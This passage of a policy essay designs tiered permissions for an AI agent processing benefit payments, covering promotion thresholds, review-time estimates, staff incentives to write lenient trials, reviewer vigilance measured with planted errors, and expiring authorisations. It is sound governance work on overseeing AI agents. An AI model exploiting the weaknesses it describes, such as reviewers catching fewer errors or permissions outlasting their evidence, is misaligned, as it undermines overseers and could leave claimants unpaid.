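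Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about advanced AI but not determine them, because the estimates are still unreliable. The sample terms follow that advice for promotion, which the official may refuse even if the agent passes every trial, but they make demotion automatic. This difference seems right when the numbers are uncertain, because a mistaken demotion takes up some staff time, while a mistaken promotion could leave claimants without money.

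### Pressure to promote

Suppose an officer takes 20 minutes to handle a file alone, 14 minutes with the agent's draft, and six minutes to check a proposed change. Without the agent, 10,000 files a month take about 3,330 hours. The opening terms would reduce this to about 1,890 hours, and using Tier 2 for every file would reduce it to 1,000 hours. In Tier 3, auditing 150 changes a week at ten minutes each would take about 110 hours a month.

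So review doesn't remove the benefit here, but it might with harder files. If checking a change properly took 14 minutes, Tier 2 would save nothing over Tier 1. The agency should time its reviewers during the trials and leave out any kind of file that takes them at least as long to check as to do themselves.

More testing usually takes less time than more review. Using Tier 2 for every file would require 600 extra test runs. If each run takes ten minutes to grade, that is a one-time effort of 100 hours, and it would save about 890 hours every month.

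The same savings give managers a strong reason to want the next promotion. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold set in advance makes a bad result harder to excuse but increases the incentive to produce a low estimate. A team that needs 900 clean runs may write easier trials or grade them leniently. Someone outside the payments team should therefore choose the letters and the graders.

The correction rate in live work can also be misleading, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. If the agent gets 5% of changes wrong and officers catch 70% of those errors, they correct 3.5% of changes. If the correction rate then falls to 1.5%, the agent's error rate may have dropped to about 2%, or it may still be 5%, with officers now catching only 30% of errors. Planted errors, which Weber and Taneja also recommend, would show which explanation is right, so the seventh term makes the officers' score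 on them a condition of promotion.

### Limits that outlast their evidence

A permission tends to stay in place after the evidence for it is out of date. If the benefit rules change in the summer, January's trials may be a poor guide to December's letters, even if the model is the same. The fifth term therefore gives every result an expiry date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* likewise doesn't let expired evidence count towards a promotion.

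An expiry date in a contract is easy to ignore when there is a backlog. The agency can make it harder to ignore by setting the agent's right to change records to expire in the payment system on the same date. If nobody has repeated the trials by then, the agent goes back to drafting letters, and a manager who wants it to do more has to ask the authorising official to restore the right.

A restriction can also last longer than it should. If the vendor fixes the agent's payment errors in March, officers may spend the rest of the year checking changes that no longer need checking. The contract could let the vendor request new trials once a quarter, at its own expense, using letters the agency chooses. The agency would count earlier failures of the same version, so the vendor couldn't get the restriction eased just by repeating the trials until the agent passed.
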